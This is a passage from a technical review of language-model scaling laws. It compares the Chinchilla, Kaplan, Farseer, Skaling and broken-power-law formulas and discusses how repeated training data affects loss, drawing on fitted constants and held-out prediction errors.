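The rest of the disagreement came from the software that searched for the constants. After the first version of the replication appeared, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors explained that they had averaged the penalty over all runs instead of summing it. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes the quantity hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the minimum. When Besiroglu and colleagues ran the search to completion, the direct fit agreed with the envelope and isoFLOP methods at about 20 tokens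 per parameter, which showed that the formula was not at fault.

The same error explains the narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to 100 random subsets of the runs to measure how much the exponent varied. Each refit also stopped early, near its starting point, so the results were nearly identical. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 resamples and found a standard error of 0.018, which corresponds to an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider than the published one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would require 600,000 runs (50² × 240).

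With realistic uncertainty, the refitted law is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations and beyond. The coefficient B, for example, is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

The model sizes in the paper are also ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated N for 50 models from their listed dimensions using the standard formula. The results differed from the reported sizes for all 50, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. Refitting the law with the recalculated sizes left all five constants within their error bars and the best ratio of tokens to parameters near 20.

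They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every N by the same factor shifts the best ratio but keeps it nearly constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters makes the ratio vary more with budget, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. When the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If β is about 0.37, an α of 0.20 means that the best model size grows as C^0.65 instead of C^0.51. Leaving out the embedding table, as Kaplan and colleagues did, distorts the sizes in a similar way.

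### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one long learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short training look less effective than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still traces the disagreement to Kaplan's reliance on the early part of training. But Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split.

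Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one part of the method at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters and budgets up to 2.6 × 10^19 operations. They used two web text datasets, OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of Hoffmann's. For each budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on the isoFLOP curve, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done.

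| Version of the experiment | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
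| Optimizer tuned by size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting point is higher than the familiar 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.88 before correcting for their large batch size.

**The last layer.** A language model ends with a layer that turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this layer's parameters or its compute. The layer holds 94 percent of the parameters used in arithmetic in the smallest of Porian's models and 8 percent in the largest. Across these models, the parameter count N grows 174-fold with the layer included and about 2,500-fold without it. Omitting the layer therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Counting it lowered the exponent of that growth by 0.13 on RefinedWeb.

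Training usually begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. For small models this was at least as long as the best training run, so they had to be trained on extra tokens to get past it. As a result, the best model at low budgets appeared too small, and its growth with budget looked too steep. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which lowered the exponent by another 0.10.

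**Learning-rate decay.** Next they matched the length of each run's learning-rate schedule to its training budget, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. The exponent fell by only 0.03. Kaplan's schedule covered 131 billion tokens, while the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion, so the learning rate had hardly begun to fall in any of them. Matched decay lowers the loss substantially, including at the larger budgets, but has little effect on which model size is best.

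**Optimizer settings.** Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models took only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on small models and fitted power laws to the best values. From the smallest model to the largest, the tuned batch size rose from about 41,000 tokens to 1.3 million, and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. They also had to lengthen the period over which the optimizer averages the size of past updates when batches were small. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent reached 0.497 on RefinedWeb. The best model size extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

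On RefinedWeb, the last layer accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34, and warmup and tuning account for about 0.10 each. These shares depend partly on the order of the corrections, and Porian and colleagues tried only one order. They also tuned the optimizer for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's law recommends, which could have biased the result toward that ratio. They argue that this is unlikely because the untuned settings worked worst for small models trained for few updates, and longer runs had less to gain from tuning.

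Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song approached the question from the opposite direction in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured by leaving out embeddings and using small models. If networks keep the same proportions as they grow, the parameters inside the layers increase with the cube of the width, while the embedding table increases only in proportion to the width. With N for parameters without embeddings, the total is therefore

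N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Fitting N_total = N + ωN^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings, to Hoffmann's models gave ω = 47,491, so embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Putting N_total into the Chinchilla law and minimizing the loss again gives a relation between the best N and compute that isn't a power law. For very small models, N_total grows only as N^(1/3), so the model-size term shrinks as N^(−α/3) and the local exponent of the best N with compute is β/(α/3+β), or 0.76 with Besiroglu's constants. This exponent rises slightly near 10 million parameters and then falls toward 0.51 for large models.

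Pearce and Song then simulated training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a single power law to the envelope. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's. They also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. The same approach explains much of a second disagreement, about how fast the lowest achievable loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent is 0.057, while the refitted Chinchilla law implies 0.178 for the reducible loss. Fitting a power law without a floor to the simulated curves, with embeddings left out, gives an exponent of 0.069.

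Both studies conclude that the uncounted parameters are the largest cause. They also conclude that obtaining Hoffmann's exponent doesn't require matched learning-rate decay, but does require a learning rate suited to each model size. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, using one learning rate for all models raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

The two papers differ on how much parameter counting explains. Pearce and Song can account for the whole gap between exponents of 0.51 and 0.73 without considering warmup, but not for Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored both the long warmup and the missing last layer, they got 0.717, so they needed two errors to get close to the exponent that Pearce and Song attribute to counting alone. The range of model sizes may be part of the reason. Pearce and Song's smallest simulated models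 have about 0.4 million total parameters, nearly all of them in embeddings. That is 100 times fewer than any model behind the Chinchilla law, and nobody has measured whether the law holds at that size. Porian's experiments are better evidence about the causes because they changed the training, although their largest compute budget was about 100 times smaller than Hoffmann's.

### One pass over abundant text

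All of Hoffmann's scaling runs used less than one epoch of data, so D and U were equal, and the data term B/D^β combines the benefit of more distinct text with the benefit of more updates. The Chinchilla model itself repeated some data, making 1.24 passes over its main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) lists problems with applying the formula outside these conditions. The formula does not distinguish unique data from repeated data. At a fixed D, its predicted loss always falls as N grows, so it cannot describe overfitting. The predicted loss also has no upper limit. With the refitted constants, the data term alone is 13.3 nats for one million tokens, while a model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.4 nats.

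The figure of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists about 143 tokens per parameter for Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.

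The best ratio may also depend on the text. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected published exponents from many studies, including three that the Chinese developer DeepSeek measured on different web datasets in 2024 and two from work by Shengbang Tong and colleagues (2026) on training with text, images and video. An exponent of 0.5 for N means that the best ratio stays constant as compute grows. The exponents show only how the ratio changes within each study, not its value.

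| Data | Exponent for N | Change in best tokens per parameter when compute grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early dataset | 0.450 | × 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, later dataset | 0.524 | × 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | × 0.3 |
| Porian, OpenWebText2 | 0.518 | × 0.8 |
| Hoffmann, C4 web text | 0.50 | × 1.0 |
| Hoffmann, computer code | 0.53 | × 0.7 |
| Tong, language | 0.47 | × 1.5 |
| Tong, vision | 0.37 | × 6.0 |

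The best ratio rises most steeply for vision. The differences among text datasets are harder to interpret, partly because nearly all these exponents come from parabola fits, which Czech and colleagues show can be biased. DeepSeek attributed its results to data quality, arguing that better text favors larger models and fewer tokens. But Porian and colleagues measured a much lower exponent than DeepSeek on the same dataset, OpenWebText2. They suspect DeepSeek's runs repeated the data, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens.

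## Grids that cross model size with data, and whether the two interact

Under the Chinchilla law, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers it by 0.10 nats, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. This is a strong assumption, since a small model might lack the capacity to make use of more text. A grid that trains every model size on every data budget can test it.

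In principle, four runs are enough to test whether model size and data interact, one for each combination of two model sizes and two token counts, D₁ and D₂. The test compares how much the extra data lowers the loss at each model size. Under an additive law, L = f(N) + g(D) + E, both losses fall by the same amount, g(D₁) − g(D₂). The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is then zero for any f and g, because ∂L/∂N = f′(N) doesn't depend on D. If the true mixed derivative is not zero, no choice of exponents can make an additive law correct. A negative value means that larger models gain more from extra data, and a positive value means that they gain less.

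An interaction estimated from the losses of four runs has about twice the random error of a single loss, so one set of four runs is rarely enough to tell whether model size and data interact. The studies below fit loss as a function of both variables, using hundreds of runs.

### The Farseer grid

The largest public grid is from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team trained about 1,000 language models over the whole project, using roughly 3 million GPU hours. Their main grid has 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters without embeddings. They trained each size on 11 to 18 amounts of data, spaced a factor of √2 apart, between 1 and 512 billion tokens. About 80 percent of the training data was English web text. They measured loss per character, not per token, on a separate set of 30 million tokens.

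Their formula, called Farseer, lets the data term change with model size:

L(N, D) = G(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

Each of the three functions of N has the form exp(a × N^p + b), which makes nine constants in all, compared with five in the Chinchilla law. The published fit is

G(N) = exp(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091)

B(N) = exp(88.01 × N^−0.1 − 6.287)

A(N) = exp(−0.124 × N^0.123 + 0.424)

Li and colleagues found these functions in three stages. First, for each model size, they calculated how much the loss fell each time the data grew by a factor of √2. Taking differences removes every part of the loss that doesn't depend on D. The differences closely followed a power law, which gave one exponent and one coefficient per model size. Second, they drew smooth curves through the exponents and coefficients. Third, they subtracted the fitted data term from every loss and fitted G(N) to what remained.

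The published constants imply the following:

| Parameters | B(N) | A(N) | Fall in loss from 10 to 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million | 829 | 0.42 | 0.036 |
| 1.13 billion | 106 | 0.31 | 0.047 |
| 6.37 billion | 19 | 0.21 | 0.058 |

The largest model has the smallest data exponent but gains the most from the extra data, because at 10 billion tokens it is still far from the best loss it can reach. Under an additive law, all three values in the last column would be the same.

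To test the formula, Li and colleagues used it to predict the loss of six runs outside the grid, the largest with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla law. When they fitted only models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error on the 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60 percent. Extending the fit to models with up to 5.4 billion parameters reduced that error to 0.06 percent.

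The formula's versions of A(N) and B(N) fit only slightly better than plain power laws, whose combined fitting error was 18 percent larger. Counting the embedding table in N made the error at 25.1 billion parameters more than four times larger. The formula also has no constant floor. As N grows without limit, the predicted loss falls to about 0.002 per character for any amount of data, which is impossible for real text, so the formula can describe only a limited range of sizes.

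### One exponent for the interaction

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler formula and reached the same conclusion about interaction. They reanalyzed 404 of the Farseer configurations, which span 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They also trained their own grid, SK-Grid, of about 130 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The training text for SK-Grid is 60 percent web pages, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. They set the learning rate and batch size for each run with a published rule, the Step Law, which they refitted to their own setup.

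First they estimated the mixed derivative without assuming a scaling law. Around each point of the Farseer grid, they fitted a small polynomial to the nearest runs, giving closer runs more weight, and read the derivatives from its coefficients. Judging by the first derivatives, the surface looked almost additive, since the effect of each resource changed only slightly with the other. But the mixed derivative was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, and it shrank in a regular way as model size (N) and data (D) grew.

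The polynomials describe the logarithm of the loss, and the logarithm of an additive law has a negative mixed derivative even though the law itself has a mixed derivative of zero. One therefore has to convert the estimated mixed derivative to ordinary units before comparing it with zero, which involves adding the product of the two first derivatives. Videau and colleagues give the conversion for the first derivatives but not for the mixed one.

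The errors of the fitted Chinchilla law provide evidence of an interaction without relying on this step. They are small in the middle of the grid and grow to several percent toward the corners, where they alternate in sign. We would expect this pattern from fitting an additive formula to a surface with an interaction.

The formula they propose adds one constant to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

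With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. With E = 0 and β = 1 it is the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used, in which k was about 0.10. Writing u for the sum inside the brackets and differentiating twice gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k − 1) × u^(k−2) × (αA/N^(α+1)) × (βB/D^(β+1))

Every factor except (k − 1) is positive, so the mixed derivative is negative whenever k is between 0 and 1. The fitted k was 0.41 on the Farseer grid and 0.31 on SK-Grid.

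Adding a third term, G/(N^μ × D^ν), to the Chinchilla law could also make the mixed derivative negative, but the formula would then predict that loss increases with model size when N is large and D is small. G would have to be negative, so the term would rise toward zero as N grows. The estimates imply that μ is only about 0.1, so at large N and small D this rise would outweigh the fall in A/N^α. The outer exponent avoids this problem because, for any positive k, the loss falls as either resource grows.

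The exponents α and β mean something different in this formula than in the additive one. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^(−αk), not N^(−α). On the Farseer grid, αk is 0.32 × 0.41, or 0.13, about half the 0.27 from the additive fit. The fitted irreducible loss also drops, from 0.45 in the additive fit to 0.03. A smaller k makes the loss flatten more slowly, and a fit can offset this with a lower irreducible loss. None of the runs is large enough to separate the two effects, so the 0.03 is not evidence that text has almost no irreducible loss.

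### How well each formula predicts held-out runs

Videau and colleagues fitted three formulas to each grid and tested them on four kinds of held-out runs: those inside the fitted range, those with larger models, those with more data, and "far" runs with both. They repeated each fit five times on different subsets. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the measured loss.

| Grid and formula | Inside the range | Larger N | Larger D | Far |
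|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, Chinchilla law | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer grid, Farseer formula | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Farseer grid, Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| SK-Grid, Farseer formula | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When only one resource goes beyond the fitted range, Skaling's errors are about a half to a third of the Chinchilla law's. In the far test, the improvement differs between the two grids. Skaling lowers the error from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on SK-Grid, but that test set contains only three runs. On the Farseer grid's seven far runs, it lowers the error from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated fits.

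How the floor E is fitted matters at least as much in that last case. Videau and colleagues also tried fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and estimating E afterwards. This cut the Chinchilla law's far error on the Farseer grid from 2.46 to 0.79 percent, well below Skaling's 1.55 percent with the same method, but raised the Chinchilla law's error for larger D from 1.98 to 2.61 percent. On SK-Grid, Skaling remained far more accurate with either method.

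Another test better reflects how developers work, since they often keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed as they scale up. Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by this ratio, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and fitted the formulas to the rest. The average error was 0.60 percent for Skaling, 0.80 percent for the Farseer formula and 2.34 percent for the Chinchilla law. Fitting a separate power law in compute to each group gave an average error of 0.99 percent. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, however, these separate fits were slightly more accurate than Skaling, with an error of 0.77 percent against 0.88 percent. A developer who has already chosen a ratio in that range therefore gains little from a two-dimensional formula.

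The interaction is also weaker in other data. On the 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla paper, k was 0.77. Skaling was slightly worse than the Chinchilla law for larger models on those runs and slightly better for more data. On a smaller Farseer grid for computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference, because poor tuning can hide or distort an interaction.

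### Fitting only the cheap edges of the grid

In a full grid, most of the compute goes into the few runs that combine a large model with a lot of data. Videau and colleagues tried leaving these out. They varied the amount of data only for the smallest models and the model size only for the shortest runs, so the runs form an L along two edges of the grid. One arm of the L shows how loss falls with data and the other how it falls with model size. Neither arm includes a large model trained on a lot of data, so the interaction between size and data has to come from the formula.

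| Grid and formula, fitted to the L | Inside the range | Larger N | Larger D | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, Chinchilla law | 2.51 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| Farseer grid, Farseer formula | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.52 | 2.37 |
| Farseer grid, Skaling | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | 2.19 | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 |
| SK-Grid, Farseer formula | 0.82 | 1.19 | 2.66 | 4.64 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

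The L takes about a tenth of the compute of the full grid on Farseer, and about a fifth on SK-Grid. Skaling fitted to the L alone predicts about as well as the Chinchilla law fitted to the full grid, or better. The Chinchilla law fitted to the L does much worse, because an additive formula can't account for what happens between the two arms.

Some of that contrast may be an artifact of the fitting. For the L on SK-Grid, the Chinchilla law's fitted A reached the search's upper limit of 10,000, so a wider search might have found a better fit. Skaling's A also reached its limit, 10 million. Oddly, Skaling predicts the far Farseer runs better from the L (1.51 percent error) than from the full grid (2.31 percent), but with only seven far runs, this could easily be chance.

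### Why two studies disagree about the Farseer formula

Li and colleagues report that the Farseer formula is five times as accurate as the Chinchilla law, while the refits on the full Farseer grid put it behind the Chinchilla law in three of the four tests. The far tests of the two studies are the easiest to compare:

| | Li and colleagues | Videau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Six, up to 25.1 billion parameters | Seven, from 2.3 to 25 billion parameters |
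| Method for the Farseer formula | Three-stage procedure | Direct search for all nine constants |
| Error of the Chinchilla law | 2.68% | 2.46% |
| Error of the Farseer formula | 0.50% | 2.43% |

The two studies nearly agree on the Chinchilla law, so the choice of held-out runs probably explains little. They disagree about the Farseer formula, most likely because of the fitting method. Li and colleagues had also tried a direct search, with more than 30,000 starting points, and got errors about ten times larger than with their three-stage procedure.

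The refits also look as if the search for the constants stopped too early. A formula with nine constants should match the fitted region at least about as well as one with five, since it can approximate the same surfaces. Yet on the full Farseer grid, the nine-constant formula's error inside the fitted range was more than twice that of the Chinchilla law. It also predicted loss at larger D better when fitted to the L-shaped subset than to the full grid, which contains far more information.

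A poor search may not be the whole explanation, however. When Videau and colleagues also ran the original three-stage procedure in their own tests, only the prediction for larger D clearly improved, to about Skaling's level. They note that the procedure needs evenly spaced amounts of data for each model size, and that holding out runs leaves gaps.

The two studies may not have fitted the same loss values either. For a 201-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, the published Farseer constants give a loss of 0.59, while the Skaling constants for the same grid give 1.18. Rounding can't account for a factor of two, so either the studies used different measures of loss or one set of printed constants is wrong. In both cases, their percentage errors are not strictly comparable.

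Neither result shows how good the Farseer formula is in general. Its fivefold advantage over the Chinchilla law depends on a dense, regular grid, a special fitting procedure, and how the Chinchilla law was fitted. Fitting that law with the method based on pairs of runs cut its far error to 0.79 percent. In practice the Farseer formula is hard to fit, and Skaling gets most of the benefit with three fewer constants.

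The two formulas also imply opposite ways to use more compute. Under the Farseer formula, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with the compute budget. Li and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow this trend, but those models' high ratios could also reflect the lower cost of running small models. Under Skaling, which was fitted to the same grid, the best ratio falls with compute as C^−0.11. Videau and colleagues also estimated the ratio without a scaling law, by finding the points where 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent more tokens lower the loss equally. These estimates fell as C^−0.14 and C^−0.15.

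At 2 × 10^25 operations, almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main grid, Skaling and these estimates give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla law gives about 380. The direction isn't a general property of the coupled formula, because Skaling's best ratio rises with compute on SK-Grid. The interaction itself doesn't affect the best split, because raising a sum to a positive power doesn't change where its minimum occurs. The condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β from the Chinchilla law therefore still applies, and the recommended split changes only because the fit gives different values for A, B, α and β.

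### Curves with breaks

All the formulas so far describe smooth curves that only fall. Some measured curves behave differently: they stay flat at first and then drop, or rise for a while and fall again, as in double descent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves by joining several power laws smoothly. For one resource x and one break, their formula is

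y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, and a is the floor. When x is much smaller than d, the square bracket is close to 1, and the reducible part falls with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the curve rises after the break. Each further break multiplies the reducible part by another bracket and adds three constants.

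They tested it on a public collection of curves that relate error to the amount of training data, fitting the smaller amounts and predicting the larger ones. Among five formulas, theirs gave the best prediction for 50 of 72 image-classification curves and 15 of 20 language curves. These counts overstate the benefit for test loss. For the five language curves that show the test loss of ordinary language models, a power law with a floor was already within 0.2 percent on all five. The broken law reduced the error on four of them, in the best case from 0.17 to 0.10 percent. The large gains were on other measures, such as the error rate of image classifiers on a new task after seeing a few examples.

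Caballero and colleagues also studied a network learning to add four-digit numbers. Its error dropped sharply at around 415 training examples. They could predict the later part of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, which is past the break. Earlier runs contain too little information about a sharp break to predict it, so a formula that can describe a sudden change cannot necessarily forecast one. They also used a simulation to examine whether removing the noise would help.

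### The Unified Neural Scaling Law

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the idea to several resources at once. Their building block for model size and data, with one break, is

K(N, D) = b × N^(−c) × D^(−c′) × [1 + (N^p × D^q / d)^(1/|f|)]^(−f)

The break occurs where N^p × D^q equals d, so its position on the data axis depends on the size of the model. This is a form of interaction that Skaling can't express. For language models that see each text once, the core of the full formula is

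L = a₀ + K(N, D) + K(N) + K(D)

The blocks K(N) and K(D) each depend on a single resource and set the limit that remains when the other resource is unlimited. Without the joint block and breaks, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. The full formula adds upper limits on the loss, such as the loss of random guessing, and terms for badly chosen settings and for overfitting on repeated data. The core alone, with one break in the joint block and none in the others, has 12 constants.

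The table compares errors on held-out runs, converted from log errors to approximate percentages. The previous formula is the additive law in the first three rows and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data in the last row.

| Runs | Previous formula | Core only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
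| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Runs with repeated data | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Caballero and colleagues obtained the data for the Chinchilla runs directly from Hoffmann and colleagues. The reduction from 1.7 to 0.4 percent seems to conflict with the Skaling study, which found almost no benefit from an interaction in the same experiments. However, the two studies held out different runs, and their data differ in precision. The recovered losses in the Skaling study are precise only to about 0.4 percent of a typical loss, so an improvement the size of the unified law's would be hard to see.

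### Telling structure from noise

This formula is so flexible that a close fit is not evidence for it. Written in logarithms, its building block is a small neural network with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per break. With enough breaks, it can match any continuous surface over a limited range as closely as desired, so it can also fit random errors in the measurements.

Caballero and colleagues guard against this by choosing the number of breaks on a validation set. For each validation point, they leave out of the fit every run that is larger in all resources, so the choice favors formulas that extrapolate well. They also compared the full law with three simpler arrangements of the same blocks, all of which can in principle match any surface equally well. On language data, the full law predicted best in 8 of 9 cases. In a separate experiment on learning rates, initial weights and training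 length, they gave the full law and a simpler version the same number of constants. The full law's error was 3.5 percent on the fitted points and 5.1 percent on held-out points, compared with 3.8 and 8.1 percent for the simpler version. The arrangement of the terms caused the larger gap on held-out points, which would have been hard to detect from the fit alone.

Outside tests give a more mixed picture of flexible formulas. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, applied the broken power law for a single resource to 192 curves from language models. Its extra constants hurt on these curves, which probably had no bend. Its typical error was about 10 percent, compared with 5 to 6 percent for a power law with a floor. The extra constants helped on 16 curves with double descent, which do bend. There the broken law's error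 was about 5 percent, compared with 12 percent for the power law.

In a typical failure, the last observed points happen to rise, and the broken law predicts that the loss will keep rising forever, although in practice such curves usually turn down again. Lee and colleagues argue that forecasts should therefore include a range of uncertainty. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million artificial curves, some with breaks and rises, to output a probability distribution for the unseen part of a curve. Its typical error was below 3 percent on the language-model curves and between 3 and 4 percent on those with double descent.

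Another warning sign is constants that change a lot when a few runs are left out. In the Skaling study, the Farseer formula's far error on its own grid averaged 2.43 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.93 between repeated fits, compared with 0.18 for Skaling. Skaling's k varied by 0.01 between five fits to the full Farseer grid. Those fits share most of their runs, so this spread understates the uncertainty, but k would have to be wrong by 0.59 for the surface to be additive.

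A stricter check would simulate losses from an additive law on the same grid, add realistic noise, and fit the coupled formula to the results. If the fitted k stayed close to 1, noise alone could not explain a value of 0.41. There could still be a systematic cause, such as learning rates that suit some combinations of model size and data better than others.

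## Experiments that repeat the training data

Most of the runs used to fit the formulas so far processed each token once, but developers who run short of text have to repeat it. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. Several teams have therefore trained models on the same text for different numbers of epochs. They agree that a few repeats do little harm, but disagree about the effect of further repeats and about how to use extra compute once the text is fixed.

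### Repeated tokens as discounted data

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained transformers with 7 million to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4, a collection of web pages. Bryant and Liu, who reused the published results, count 324 runs covering 232 combinations of model size, unique data and training length, 198 of which involved more than one pass through the data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget, training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same number of fresh tokens.

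To describe the results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla law with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose value. The first repeat adds almost as much as a pass over fresh data, but after R* repeats, another pass adds only about 37 percent as much. D_eff can never exceed U × (1 + R*), however long training lasts. The same kind of discount applies to parameters when a model is larger than the compute-optimal size for its unique data.

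This formula cannot describe overfitting. D_eff always grows with R, and the discount on parameters doesn't depend on R, so the predicted loss can only fall as training continues. D_eff also never drops below U, so the formula predicts that repetition never leaves a model worse than a single epoch would. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested this bound by comparing 80 repeated runs with one-epoch runs on the same amount of unique data. The repeated run ended with the higher loss in 21 of the 80 comparisons. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that loss could rise and, as Kim and colleagues note, left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

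### Adding a penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues instead counted repeated tokens the same as new ones and added a separate penalty for repetition. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text, for up to 16 epochs. The 81 runs with repetition cover a narrower range, from 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million unique tokens.

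First they fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs. Then they used it to predict each repeated run as if all of its tokens were fresh, and took the difference between measured and predicted loss as the cost of repetition. This cost was higher for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest formula they tried has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

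A second version raises N/U to a power κ. A third has four constants and replaces the penalty with

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The fitted values were δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Since δ is above 1, each additional epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

The table uses their fitted constants to calculate the loss of a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

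| Epochs | All tokens treated as fresh | Effective data | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The two formulas for repeated data give nearly the same loss up to four epochs. By 16 epochs they differ by 0.33 nats, and only the penalty formula has a minimum.

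Across all the repeated runs, the effective-data formula explained 58 percent of the variance in loss, the one-constant penalty 95 percent and the four-constant penalty more than 99 percent. The ranking was the same when Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formulas to the public runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which included runs of up to 64 epochs, but the constants changed a great deal. In the one-constant version, P was 0.0231 on Lovelace and colleagues' own runs and 0.0029 on the public runs, an eightfold difference. In the four-constant version, δ dropped to 1.04 on the public runs.

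### Training the models that each formula favors

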